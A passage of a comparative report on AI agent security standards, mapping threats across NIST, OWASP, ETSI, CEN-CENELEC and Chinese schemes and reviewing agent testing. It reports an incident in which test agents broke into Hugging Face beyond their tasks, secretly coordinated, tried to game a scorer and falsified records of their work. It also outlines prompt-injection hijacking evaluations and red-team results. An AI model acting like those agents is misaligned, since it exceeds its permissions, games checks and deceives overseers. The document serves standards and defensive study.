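The next table compares six threats from the earlier sections. "Absent" means the scheme has no category, clause or heading that clearly describes the threat.

| Threat | NIST taxonomy (2025) | OWASP agentic list | EN 304 223 | prEN 18282 | TC260 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | NISTAML.015 | ASI01 | 5.1.2-2 | 10.6 | Monitoring for injection attacks in GB/T 45654 |
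| Misuse of a permitted tool | Absent; the results have entries | ASI02 | Absent; 5.1.2-6 limits the damage | Absent from the headings; 10.3 if a hostile input caused it | "Tool abuse", a stated reason for the planned mandatory standard |
| Excess permission | Absent | ASI03 | 5.1.2-6 | Absent from the headings | "Loss of control over permissions", another stated reason for that standard |
| Poisoned memory | No entry of its own; NISTAML.015 if hidden instructions planted the note | ASI06 | Absent; 5.2.1-3.1 recommends being able to restore a good state | 10.1 | Probably outside Framework 2.0's definition of data poisoning |
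| Malicious plug-in | Supply chain attacks; NISTAML.015 if its output misleads the model | ASI04 | Principle 7; 5.1.2-7 | Outside the scope if it contains ordinary malware; 10.6 if its output misleads the model | Software flaws, an application risk |
| Forged message between agents | Absent | ASI07 | Absent | Absent from the headings | Draft guide on agent interaction, July 2026 |

OWASP's agentic list is the only one with a separate entry for each of the six threats, but the choice of threats favours it, because all six are typical of agents and OWASP wrote the list for agents. The agentic list would have gaps if the table included membership inference or model inversion, both of which ETSI and CEN-CENELEC name.

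Some of NIST's gaps may close in the next edition, which is still a draft.

The table also doesn't distinguish between different kinds of match. ASI03 describes a problem with permissions, while ETSI's 5.1.2-6 is a rule that would reduce that problem. NISTAML.015 and ASI01 both describe attacks, but the table doesn't show whether they cover the same attacks.

### NIST's method for relating two documents

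NIST has a method for describing such matches more precisely. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024, NIST IR 8477) uses the term "concept crosswalk" for a table that shows that two items are related but not how, so readers still have to study both documents to find out. The report is for people who map other documents to NIST's, but the method can also compare two non-NIST documents.

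The mapper begins by writing down who will use the mapping and why, what kinds of item it will compare, in which direction, and how complete it will be. For two similar sets of items, the mapper then gives each pair one of five relations:

- equal, if both items cover the same things
- subset, if the second item covers everything in the first and more
- superset, if the first covers everything in the second and more
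- intersecting, if they overlap but each covers something that the other does not
- unrelated, if they do not overlap.

The mapper also has to state whether the comparison is based on the two items' wording, their meaning, or the result of carrying them out. The basis can change the answer. Scarfone and colleagues compare two NIST outcomes on managing identities that differ only in that one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The two outcomes intersect when compared by wording, but they are equal in meaning if both words refer to the same people.

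This method works best when the two items in most pairs are equal or one contains the other, as with two editions of a standard. "Intersecting" is the least informative of the overlapping relations because it does not show what the items have in common. Scarfone and colleagues warn that software cannot automatically convert it into a more descriptive relation, so an expert has to re-examine the pair.

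Applying the method to threat classifications extends it further, because the items that Scarfone and colleagues list as examples include controls, requirements and skills, but not threats. Two lists of attacks can still be compared as sets, but an attack can't be compared with a requirement in this way. ETSI's rule on permissions, for instance, is not a subset of "excess permission". NIST has another style of mapping for items that help achieve each other, but it doesn't fit here because excess permission is something to prevent. A bare crosswalk is therefore the best available option for ETSI's provisions, unless the mapper invents a relation such as "reduces".

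### Two pairs, step by step

Suppose the furniture company records attacks under NIST's taxonomy and wants to find the matching categories in the other schemes. It compares categories by meaning, starting with data poisoning in NIST's taxonomy and CEN-CENELEC's draft.

1. **Compare the definitions.** NIST's covers tampering with training data. CEN and CENELEC add data that a finished model uses while running or looks up.
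2. **Find an attack that fits both.** The supplier's "Malmö terms" threads do, because the company trains its agent on them.
3. **Look for one that fits only the European definition.** A false price list on the shared drive does, if the agent looks it up while answering a request.
4. **Look for one that fits only NIST's definition.** There isn't one, because the European definition also covers tampering with training data.
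5. **Record the relation.** NIST's category is a subset of the European one.

By name alone, the company would have recorded the two categories as equal.

The second pair is NIST's indirect prompt injection and OWASP's ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) treats persistence as the main issue in ASI06, because the corrupted material remains available and affects later decisions. An email whose hidden text makes the agent save a false address for contracts fits both categories, but one that makes the agent send the tender files immediately fits only NIST's, because it stores nothing in the agent's memory.

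Of the two categories, only ASI06 covers an attack in which the temporary worker types the false address himself and tells the agent to remember it. This poisons the agent's memory, but NIST would call it direct prompt injection. Each category therefore covers attacks that the other does not, so their relation is "intersecting".

This result assumes that ASI06 requires persistence. Sotiropoulos describes ASI06 as covering an agent's short-term context as well as its long-term memory. Someone classifying the attack could therefore argue that any hostile email poisons the context as soon as the agent reads it, which would make indirect prompt injection a subset of ASI06.

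### OWASP's ten entries and the five European kinds of attack

This report's own mapping, below, matches each entry in OWASP's agentic list to the closest in meaning of the five kinds of attack in prEN 18282. OWASP, CEN and CENELEC have not reviewed it. The descriptions of the entries come from Sotiropoulos and from *OWASP / Agentic Top 10*, a more detailed summary by the company LatticeFlow.

The mapping does not match an attack to an entry if the attack only triggers the threat that the entry describes. Otherwise, data poisoning would match almost every entry, because a false note in an agent's memory can start a cascade of failures, mislead a manager or make the agent act against its owner.

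| Entry | Closest European kind | Relation | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Model evasion | Subset | A hostile input changes what the agent does. Evasion also covers inputs that set no new goal, such as the doctored invoice. |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Model evasion | Intersecting | A hostile input can cause the misuse, but so can an honest user's ambiguous request. |
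| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | None | Unrelated | Inherited passwords and permissions are a matter for conventional security. |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Model poisoning | Intersecting | Both cover a tampered model from outside. OWASP adds tools and other agents, and the draft adds attacks on a company's own training process. |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Model evasion | Intersecting | Hostile text can make an agent write harmful code, but a malicious software package can do damage without fooling the model. |
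| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Data poisoning | Subset | The draft covers false data that the agent stores or looks up, and also training data. |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | None | Unrelated | The weakness is in the channel between the agents. |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | None | Unrelated | The entry describes how a fault spreads. The draft deals with spread under its "control" measures, not as a kind of attack. |
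| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | None | Unrelated | The attacker's target is a person. |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | None | Unrelated | The entry describes how an agent behaves, whatever made it do so. |

Two entries are subsets of a European kind, three intersect with one, and five are unrelated to any. No entry is equal to a European kind or a superset of one.

Someone else doing this mapping could reasonably get very different totals. The draft treats prompt injection separately from the five kinds, so a stricter reader could conclude that it is not model evasion. ASI01, ASI02 and ASI05 would then match none of the five kinds, and only ASI04 and ASI06 would still have a match.

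A more generous mapper could find matches for nine entries, all except ASI03:

- ASI07 would intersect with data poisoning if a forged message counted as data that the model uses while running.
- ASI08 and ASI09 would also intersect with data poisoning if the mapper counted the false note that started the trouble.
- ASI10 would intersect with model poisoning, because a tampered model can produce a rogue agent.

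Even the classification of ASI03 is open to argument. The draft counts weaknesses in a model's configuration as model flaws, and its definition of configuration includes "integration settings". A mapper who treated access to the shared drive as an integration setting could therefore call excess permission a model flaw. However, the draft limits configuration to settings that influence the model's behaviour, and access to a drive mostly affects how much damage that behaviour can do.

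The number of entries with a match therefore ranges from two to nine, depending on who does the mapping. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about where prompt injection fits in the draft, which CEN and CENELEC could settle in the final text.

### Published crosswalks

OWASP compares its own two lists of agent risks in an appendix to AIVSS, its scoring system. The appendix gives each entry in the agentic top ten one primary and two secondary matches among the ten AIVSS risks. OWASP says it does not claim a strict one-to-one correspondence.

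Two of the AIVSS risks, Agent Untraceability and Insecure Agent Critical Systems Interaction, are not the primary match for any entry in the top ten. The table gives Agent Access Control Violation as the primary match for ASI10, but OWASP explains that AIVSS treats rogue agents as the result of combined failures in access control, traceability and goal enforcement, not as a separate vulnerability. OWASP produced both lists and says the top ten is largely based on the AIVSS categories. Since even these two lists don't match exactly, lists from different countries are unlikely to.

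OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026) maps the agentic list to AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, and back again, so users can start from whichever document they know. It also identifies eight areas where AIUC-1 may need new or broader requirements, including agent identity and limits on running agents. A company that already follows AIUC-1 will probably find these gaps more useful than the matches, because they show what it still has to do.

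Security companies publish mappings too. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06* traces memory poisoning to three entries in OWASP's 2025 LLM list: Prompt Injection, Data and Model Poisoning, and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses. LatticeFlow maps OWASP's ten agentic entries to 41 controls. It uses one test, which checks whether a person must approve high-risk actions, for at least five of the entries. Threats listed separately can therefore lead a company to the same safeguard.

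These crosswalks are hard to judge without knowing whether another expert would have made the same choices. The AIVSS appendix does not give a rate of agreement between independent mappers. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that mappers write down a reason for each relation, and that other experts review a sample of any mapping to reduce individual bias and inconsistency.

EchoLeak provides some indirect evidence of how much experts disagree. Microsoft classified it under one heading, as did Sotiropoulos and colleagues, while Reddy and Gujral used five. But they worked with different lists for different purposes, so the variation does not show how much they would have disagreed over the same list. A proper test would give several experts the same definitions and the same pairs, then count how often they chose the same relation.

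### One term, several scopes

Matching categories by name can cause errors, even with the most familiar terms. The table applies six definitions of data poisoning to three attacks on the furniture company. The OWASP row uses the definition in Sotiropoulos's slides, which covers training data and "embedding data", meaning numerical search indexes.

| Definition | Planted threads in mail used for training | False price list on the shared drive | False address in the agent's memory |
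|---|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy | Yes | No | No |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Yes | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes | No | No |
| prEN 18282 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OWASP LLM list (2025) | Yes | Yes, if the agent finds it through such an index | Unclear; ASI06 covers it |
| TC260 Framework 2.0 | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |

The definitions differ partly because the schemes have different categories for related attacks. NIST classifies planted documents as indirect prompt injection, and OWASP classifies poisoned memory as ASI06. CEN and CENELEC adapted their definition from a draft international standard, ISO/IEC 27090, not from the AI Act.

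These differences can make incident figures misleading. Suppose two companies each find one false price list and one false address in an agent's memory. The company using NIST's definition would report no data poisoning, while the one using the European draft would report two cases.

Terms for leaks cause a similar problem. The theft of tender files is a privacy compromise in NIST's taxonomy, and the nearest of the five European kinds is the confidentiality attack. The European definition could cover the files, since it introduces its examples with "for instance", but none of those examples is a document that the system has read, so a reader relying on them might leave the files out.

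A crosswalk can avoid much of this confusion by stating each term's scope beside it, for example "data poisoning (training data only)", and naming one attack that falls just outside that scope.

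## What the schemes leave out, and what that shows about priorities

The schemes differ in how they name problems and in which ones they treat as security problems. They differ on whether a threat needs an attacker, whether harmful content is a security matter, and whether every agent must be identifiable and traceable. Many of these choices have simpler explanations than what each side fears.

### An attack that nobody ordered

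In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had set them exercises in exploiting software flaws, and some of the exercises were impossible by mistake. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack, even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. They seemed to want mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get a passing score on tasks they could not do.

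OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read closely, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. The totals are therefore approximate, but the main finding, that the agents they were studying organised the attack themselves, does not depend on exact numbers.

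Whether this incident had an attacker depends on whose systems an analyst is classifying. Hugging Face could record it as an ordinary intrusion by OpenAI's agents. The table classifies it from the side of OpenAI, whose own agents had gone beyond their task without an outsider directing them.

| Scheme | Category for the incident |
|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy (2025) | None, because no adversary attacked OpenAI's agents |
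| NIST's work in 2026 | An uncompromised model in CAISI's request for information; a "control incident" in the October practices |
| OWASP agentic list | ASI10 Rogue Agents |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | No named category; general duties on system failure, permissions and logs |
| prEN 18282 | None, because the draft deals with attacks by unauthorised third parties |
| TC260 framework | AI that escapes human control, a derivative risk |
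| China's planned mandatory standard | "Intent deviation" fits, but the standard will cover only products and services for the public |

OWASP's category fits the incident best. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe rogue agents in terms of "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", and the incident had all three. For example, some agents tried to conceal what they had done by falsifying the records of their own work. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* explains that the entry depends on how an agent behaves after it goes astray, not on the original cause. An analyst could therefore classify the incident before knowing its cause. However, ASI10 also covers agents that an outsider has compromised, which may need a different remedy.

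NIST's "control incident" fits too, but its condition that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent is hard to apply to groups of agents. Wijk and colleagues found that one agent had become a coordinator. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that came from it, directly or through others. If the coordinator counted as an adversary, those nine would have been following an adversary's instructions, and their part in the attack would not be a control incident. It makes more sense to treat the whole group as the source of the attack, since OpenAI was running all of the agents.

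An operator could comply with ETSI's standard and still know as little as OpenAI did, because analysing the logs is optional.

The Chinese term for loss of control also fits only in part. Tsinghua CISS distinguishes two senses of it. The first clearly applies, because the agents stopped following their rules. The second, people losing the ability to manage a system, applies less clearly, because OpenAI could presumably have stopped the agents but did not know there was anything to stop.

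### Harmful answers

Suppose the furniture company puts a chat assistant on its website, and a customer asks why a rival's tables are cheaper. Although nobody has attacked the assistant, it falsely answers that the rival uses stolen timber.

In China, this answer would count against the assistant in a test under GB/T 45654, which lists defamation as one of its 31 content risks. OWASP's list for language model applications covers it under Misinformation, at least if someone acts on it. NIST's taxonomy, ETSI's standard and the scope of CEN-CENELEC's draft do not cover it.

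Now suppose a customer gets the assistant to write a pamphlet calling for the overthrow of a government. Under NIST's taxonomy, this is an attack only if the customer got around a technical restriction imposed by the company. Under GB/T 45654, the answer would fail the test if the pamphlet incited subversion of the Chinese state, whether the customer had tricked the assistant or just asked. NIST lets the system's owner decide what the system must not produce, while in China the state decides.

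This is the clearest difference between China and the other two sides, but it does not mean that Western governments consider harmful content unimportant. The EU deals with illegal content online mainly through another law, the Digital Services Act. In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, so a binding American standard could hardly contain a list like China's. China also has one regulator, the CAC, for both online content and much of AI, which makes it easier to cover both in one document.

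### Identifying an agent

Traceability can mean that a company knows which of its own agents did something, or that outsiders can find out whose agent they are dealing with. NIST's work on agent identity and ETSI's rule on logs mostly serve the first purpose. China's identity codes also serve the second, because they are meant for cases where agents from different organisations work together.

OWASP has also worked on the second purpose. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, has put OWASP's proposal for an "Agentic Naming Service" into operation. A company's naming service and a national system of codes could do much the same job technically. They differ mainly in who controls the register, and so who can refuse to list an agent or remove it.

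None of the schemes yet requires every agent to have an identity that outsiders can check. China has gone furthest, but its standards on identity codes are only guidance. Registration could become mandatory if the government extends its filing system to agents.

At a security conference, Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of China's industry ministry, gave a legal reason for concern about agents' identity. He said that when agents sign contracts, carry out transactions and use resources by themselves, it is hard to say who is responsible and what counts as exceeding their authority. *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* (2026), a report on the conference in the state economic newspaper 经济日报, adds that he thought trust based on identity might fail because agents operate so much like people. An identity code could show that the furniture company's agent signed a contract, but not whether the manager had authorised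 it to.

In the Hugging Face incident, the agents chose their own names on the message board, which helped investigators follow who did what. But in roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified passages, always on a small scale. An official identity code would not have prevented this. It can show which agent a record belongs to, but investigators also need a record that the agent cannot change.

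### From categories to priorities

What a body lists, ranks high or makes binding is some evidence of what it fears most, but these three kinds of evidence are not equally strong.

Listing a risk takes little effort, so a list is weak evidence of a government's priorities. TC260's Framework 2.0 lists nearly thirty risks, from biased data to weapons, and readers can't tell from the list alone which matter most to the Chinese government. A ranking is somewhat better evidence because whoever writes it has to choose between risks, but of the schemes compared here only OWASP's ranks them, and it reflects the views of practitioners, not of a government. Binding rules are the best evidence, because governments have to enforce them and companies have to pay to comply.

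By this measure, China's main priority has been controlling content. Sheehan and Singer found that the country wrote its binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content, and less to address privacy, discrimination and jobs. They did not expect this to change, although they saw growing attention to open-source models, weapons and loss of control. The planned mandatory standard for agents could be the first major exception if its requirements cover agents' actions, as the reasons given for it suggest they will.

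Binding rules are an unreliable guide to priorities in Europe and the United States too, because they reflect how willing a government is to regulate as well as which threats worry it. The EU's AI Act names data poisoning but not prompt injection, which would suggest that the EU worries more about data poisoning. NIST and OWASP issue only voluntary guidance, which would suggest that the United States isn't worried about any of these threats.

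### Laws, dates, drafters and readers

A document's contents may depend on the law it supports. CEN and CENELEC took their five kinds of attack from Article 15(5), so the choice reflects the priorities of the legislators who passed the Act in 2024, before agents were in wide use. The EU addresses loss of control elsewhere, in its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, which names it as a systemic risk that developers of the most capable models should manage. The law only partly explains what a document covers, because legislators also choose what to put in the law. GB/T 45654, for example, supports Chinese rules on generative AI, and the Chinese state chose to include content in those rules.

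NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) follows the research literature on adversarial machine learning rather than any particular law. It leaves out failures without an adversary because that literature does. The omission reflects the scope of one publication and is little evidence of what worries the American government.

Much of the difference in how the schemes treat agents comes from when they were written. NIST's 2025 taxonomy barely covers agents, but NIST did much of its other work on them in 2026, the same year TC260 added its long appendix. Comparing the taxonomy with TC260's latest framework would therefore make the United States look far less interested in agents than it is.

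Publication dates can also be misleading. ETSI's standard and OWASP's agentic list were published in the same week. But ETSI's provisions go back to a British draft from 2024, while Sotiropoulos and colleagues say they designed OWASP's entries to respond to incidents, some of them from 2025.

Who drafted a document explains less about what it leaves out than one might expect. Apostol Vassilev and Hyrum Anderson, two of the six people who wrote NIST's taxonomy, were also on the board that reviewed OWASP's agentic list nine months later. The list includes rogue agents, which the taxonomy excludes. The two men's views may have changed in the meantime, but the simpler explanation is that the documents have different purposes.

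In China, the makeup of the drafting group probably affected how broad the list is. Sheehan and Singer report that the CAC guided the work on Framework 2.0, and that the participants included companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, research laboratories, universities and technical organisations close to the government. A group this varied is likely to produce a broader list than a few specialists in attacks on machine learning would.

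The intended reader also affects what a list includes. A ministry can do something about unemployment caused by AI, but the furniture company's IT department can't, so a list written for the department doesn't need to mention it. Sheehan and Singer concluded that Framework 2.0 was mainly for readers in China, including ministries, standards bodies and AI developers. One piece of evidence was its release at a Chinese cybersecurity event instead of at the UN General Assembly the following week.

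The framework's intended audience affects how seriously to take its warnings about loss of control. The warnings are more likely to reflect real concern if the framework is mainly a plan for Chinese officials. If it were mainly diplomatic, TC260 might have included them to make China look responsible abroad. TC260 published an official English translation, so it may well have had both audiences in mind.

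### Differences within each side

If the schemes reflected national priorities, bodies from the same region should agree with each other more than with bodies elsewhere. The table compares the schemes on the three questions of scope.

| Scheme | Harm without an attacker | Harmful content | Identity and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy | Excluded | Only when someone gets around the owner's restrictions | No category |
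| OWASP's two lists | Included in ASI10 | Misinformation | Abuse of identity is a risk (ASI03) |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Partly included, through system failure and unexpected inputs | Not covered | Logs required, but not a separate identity for each agent |
| prEN 18282 | Excluded | Not covered, unless an attack caused it | Not in the scope or headings |
| Chinese documents | Included | Included, with 31 risks | Identity codes, as guidance |

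NIST's taxonomy and CEN-CENELEC's draft both require a threat to involve an attacker. OWASP's agentic list is closer to the Chinese documents, which also include threats without one, and ETSI falls in between. NIST's practices on control incidents, however, cover the attacker-free cases that its taxonomy excludes. The bodies divide differently on data poisoning, where NIST and ETSI agree on a definition and CEN and CENELEC use a broader one.

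On these points, bodies from the same region differ about as much as bodies from different regions, so comparing one pair of documents reveals little about national priorities. Comparing only NIST's taxonomy with TC260's framework might suggest that Americans care about attackers and the Chinese care about loss of control, whereas comparing OWASP's agentic list with CEN-CENELEC's draft would suggest that Americans are the ones who care about loss of control.

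None of the four American and European bodies has anything like TC260's list of prohibited subjects, so national differences are a reasonable explanation for how the schemes treat content. They are a less clear explanation for how the schemes treat identity, because American bodies are working on it too. China differs there mainly in building a common national system.

Chinese experts do not share a single classification either. *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls existing classifications of language model risks fragmented. It proposes two dimensions, risks that arise inside the model and risks from its use, and grades risks as high, medium or low. TC260's scheme has three classes and five levels. At the conference where Zhao Zhiguo spoke, Zhao Chunjiang of the Chinese Academy of Engineering sorted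 AI security risks into four layers: data, model, application and infrastructure.

This may be partly because the field is still new. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), by CAICT, the state research institute that led the alliance's OpenClaw guide, describes AI's risks as more varied and harder to test for than those of ordinary network and data security. It describes the defences as still exploratory. Much the same is true in the United States and Europe, and people in a new field often produce several classifications before settling on one.

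### What each side says it wants

Stated aims are also evidence of priorities, although officials have reasons to present their work in the best light. In the opening pages of NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues describe the agency's mission as promoting "U.S. innovation and industrial competitiveness". One aim of NIST's initiative on agent standards is American leadership in international standards bodies.

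The taxonomy's categories show little sign of either aim, and European and American companies could use its definitions equally easily. American influence is easier to see in who uses the schemes. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services refer to OWASP's guidance on agents or build it into their products. ETSI's guide also relies on American lists of threats. This is a kind of leadership, but it comes from publishing useful lists early.

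The EU says the AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights while supporting innovation. CEN-CENELEC's draft reflects the protective aim in the systems it covers, such as software that ranks job applicants. Its five kinds of attack reflect that aim less, because they could appear in a security standard for almost any AI system. The EU's concern for industry is easier to see in its decision to postpone the high-risk rules. ETSI also has an interest in being first, and it announced its standard as "a world first".

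Chinese statements are more open about competition over rules. The telecoms newspaper 人民邮电报 describes influence over rules as a core part of competitiveness. It presents the planned mandatory standard as a way to export China's approach to governance and gain more say over international rules for agents. The newspaper also praises China Mobile, one of the standard's drafters, so it had reason to make the project sound important. Zhao Zhiguo was more diplomatic. He called for China to take an active part in making and coordinating global rules and to set up a platform for dialogue on agent security.

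Other Chinese statements put more weight on agreement with the rest of the world. In a China Daily article, an expert named Hong says that Framework 2.0 brings China closer to international norms and that the country is offering "a China solution" to global AI governance. These aims are compatible up to a point, since a Chinese standard can define prompt injection the same way an American one does and still include content tests that few other countries would accept.

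The documents partly support these claims. According to Geopolitechs, Framework 2.0 calls for developing global rules through the UN, the G20, APEC and BRICS. The English edition planned for the mandatory standard also suggests that the government is not thinking only of Chinese companies. However, Sheehan and Singer see the framework as an attempt to lead by example that does not lay the groundwork for any specific international agreement.

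They also judge that China currently gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks, in both rhetoric and practice. Recent documents on agents fit this view. The policy opinions of May 2026 encourage wider use of agents, and 人民邮电报 says the mandatory standard will leave reasonable room for innovation. American and European officials also say they want both security and growth, so this aim does little to explain why their schemes differ from China's.

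## Testing agents, and whether results could count abroad

Suppose the maker of the furniture company's office agent wants to sell it in Europe, the United States and China. A laboratory in Munich has tested the agent and found that it usually ignores instructions hidden in emails. No agreement requires anyone in the United States or China to accept that result, so a customer in Chicago or a regulator in Beijing could ask for new tests.

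### From a requirement to recognition

For a test to count abroad, six things have to be in place:

- a requirement, such as a rule that the agent must not send files to strangers because a hostile email asked for them
- a test, such as a set of 500 hostile emails and a way to score the agent's reactions
- evidence, meaning the records of the test and the version and settings of the agent
- an assessor, who judges the evidence
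- a certificate, which states that the agent met the requirement
- recognition, meaning that another country accepts the certificate or the evidence behind it.

The table shows how far each side has got with these links for agents.

| Link | United States | Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Voluntary guidance from NIST and OWASP | EN 304 223, which is voluntary; the AI Act for high-risk agents, from December 2027 | Voluntary guides; a mandatory standard is planned |
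| Test | Research tests by CAISI and public benchmarks | Work in progress at ETSI and CEN-CENELEC | Standard tests of what a model writes, but not of what an agent does |
| Evidence | Whatever the customer asks for | Technical documentation for high-risk agents | A security assessment for public services that have to register |
| Assessor | CAISI for some models; private firms | Usually the provider itself | The provider or a firm it hires, with review by the regulator |
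| Certificate | Private schemes only | The provider's declaration of conformity | Registration of the service, which does not certify an agent's security |
| Recognition | None | Throughout the EU | None abroad |

Europe comes closest to a complete system for testing agents and recognising the results, but only for high-risk agents and only within its own market. Under the AI Act, the provider of an agent that ranks job applicants will assess its own product and sign a declaration of conformity, which will count in every member state. This self-assessment makes recognition abroad harder to negotiate, because other governments would have to trust a company's assessment of its own product.

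In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing how well advanced models can hack, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. These tests measure the harm a model could do to others, while the Munich laboratory measured what an outsider could make the agent do. The White House is keeping its framework private, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, so foreign regulators cannot compare it with their own.

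### What the European and Chinese tests would check

TS 104 216, ETSI's specification for checking conformity with EN 304 223, was still in development in January 2026, according to Wired-Gov, a British news site for the public sector. Some provisions of EN 304 223 will be easy to check. For example, an assessor can compare the office agent's settings with its job to see whether it has only the permissions it needs. The duty to withstand attacks is much harder to check, because ETSI set no limit on how many attacks may succeed.

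Clause 11 of CEN and CENELEC's prEN 18282 covers testing in about three pages. It has parts on poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality, exploitation of the model, and composite attacks. The part on adversarial inputs covers choosing the relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and making assumptions about what the attacker knows. Prompt injection has no part of its own, so a laboratory would have to decide whether prompt injection through hostile emails belongs under adversarial inputs or composite attacks.

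Another part, on "life cycle triggers", presumably covers the events that require a provider to test again. For an agent, these ought to include gaining a new tool. The final part, on acceptance criteria, is less than a page long, so it is unlikely to set a separate pass mark for each kind of attack.

In China, a provider that has to register a generative AI service submits a security assessment, which it can do itself or commission from an outside firm. The tests in GB/T 45654 cover a service's answers, but TC260 has started to work on agents' actions too. According to SESEC, it discussed a draft of general security requirements for agent applications at its March 2026 meetings, along with proposals for a basic agent security specification and for rules on the data agents process. All of these set requirements, and tests for them would still have to be developed.

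The most detailed Chinese proposal for testing comes from Han and three colleagues at China Mobile. In July 2026 they submitted a draft with 55 metrics in four dimensions to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

| Dimension | Metrics | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model-native security | 10 | Inventing facts; bias; producing harmful content |
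| Interaction security | 14 | Obeying hidden instructions; acting without permission; handing risky actions to a person |
| Operational security | 9 | Emergency shutdown; drifting from the goal; collusion between agents |
| Basic security | 22 | Poisoned memory; malicious plug-ins; forged identities; filing with the authorities |

Many of these tests examine what an agent does. To test memory, the evaluator plants a malicious instruction in one session, then starts a new session and checks whether the agent acts on it. To test a group of agents, the evaluator puts a false conclusion into their shared knowledge base and checks whether the agents adopt it without verifying it. This resembles the case in which the office agent passed a false bank account to the accounting agent.

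Each metric is a simple pass rate:

metric value = test cases passed ÷ all test cases

A late response counts as a failure. The evaluator converts each value to a score out of 100, takes a weighted average within each dimension, and averages the four dimensions. An agent that scores 80 or more can be rated low-risk, one that scores 60 to 80 is medium-risk, and one that scores below 60 is high-risk and should go offline immediately.

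Averaging can hide a serious weakness. Three of the metrics directly concern hidden instructions, one in the interaction dimension and two in basic security (for search results and for data from outside services). With equal weights, an agent that obeys every hidden instruction in all three tests but passes everything else would score 92.9 for interaction, 90.9 for basic security and 100 for each of the other two dimensions, or about 96 overall.

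Han and colleagues add a second condition, that a low-risk agent must have no high-risk or medium-risk defects, but they don't explain which condition prevails when an agent scores 96 and has a serious defect. They also let evaluators change the weights to suit the agent, the industry or the regulator, so two laboratories could run identical tests on the same agent and give it different scores.

### CAISI's hijacking study

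The American government's best-known test of agents is from January 2025. CAISI, NIST's unit for advanced AI, describes it in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The unit tested agents running on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models that best resisted hijacking. "Hijacking" means indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions.

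CAISI used AgentDojo, a free testing framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. The framework simulates an office, a travel service, a chat program and a bank, and gives the agent tools to use in each. In every scenario, the agent gets a legitimate task, such as summarising mail, and encounters data containing hostile instructions. The attack succeeds if the agent carries them out.

CAISI first fixed errors in the framework and added more serious hostile tasks, such as running a program from an untrusted address or sending all of a user's files to a stranger. It then worked with testers from the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks aimed at this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others they had held back, so the result did not depend on attacks that worked only on the tasks used to develop them.

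The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest one included in AgentDojo. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that an attacker could successfully attack the furniture company's agent without knowing much about the company.

In a separate experiment, CAISI tested five hostile tasks, from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded in 57% of single attempts on average, but the rate varied widely by task. Stealing a large amount of data rarely worked, while running a malicious program often worked and could do great damage. A buyer can therefore learn little from the average about which attacks to worry about.

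When CAISI repeated each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Repetition matters because a model can react differently to the same email at different times, and an attacker can easily send another. If every attack had an independent 57% chance of success on each try, the chance of an attack failing all 25 times would be less than one in a billion. A rise to only 80% means that the agent resisted some attacks nearly every time. A laboratory therefore has to test repeated attacks, because it cannot calculate their risk from the average success rate of single attacks.

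### Newer models and stronger attackers

The 81% figure is for a model from 2024. The best models have since become much harder to fool, but testers with enough time and skill still succeed.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-month public competition that collected 1.8 million attacks on agents running on 22 models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models. Participants found at least one successful attack on every model, although attacks succeeded far more often on some models than on others.

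CAISI also found that attacks developed against the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. If a laboratory develops a shared collection of test attacks against a weak model, a more resistant one may therefore pass easily without being secure.

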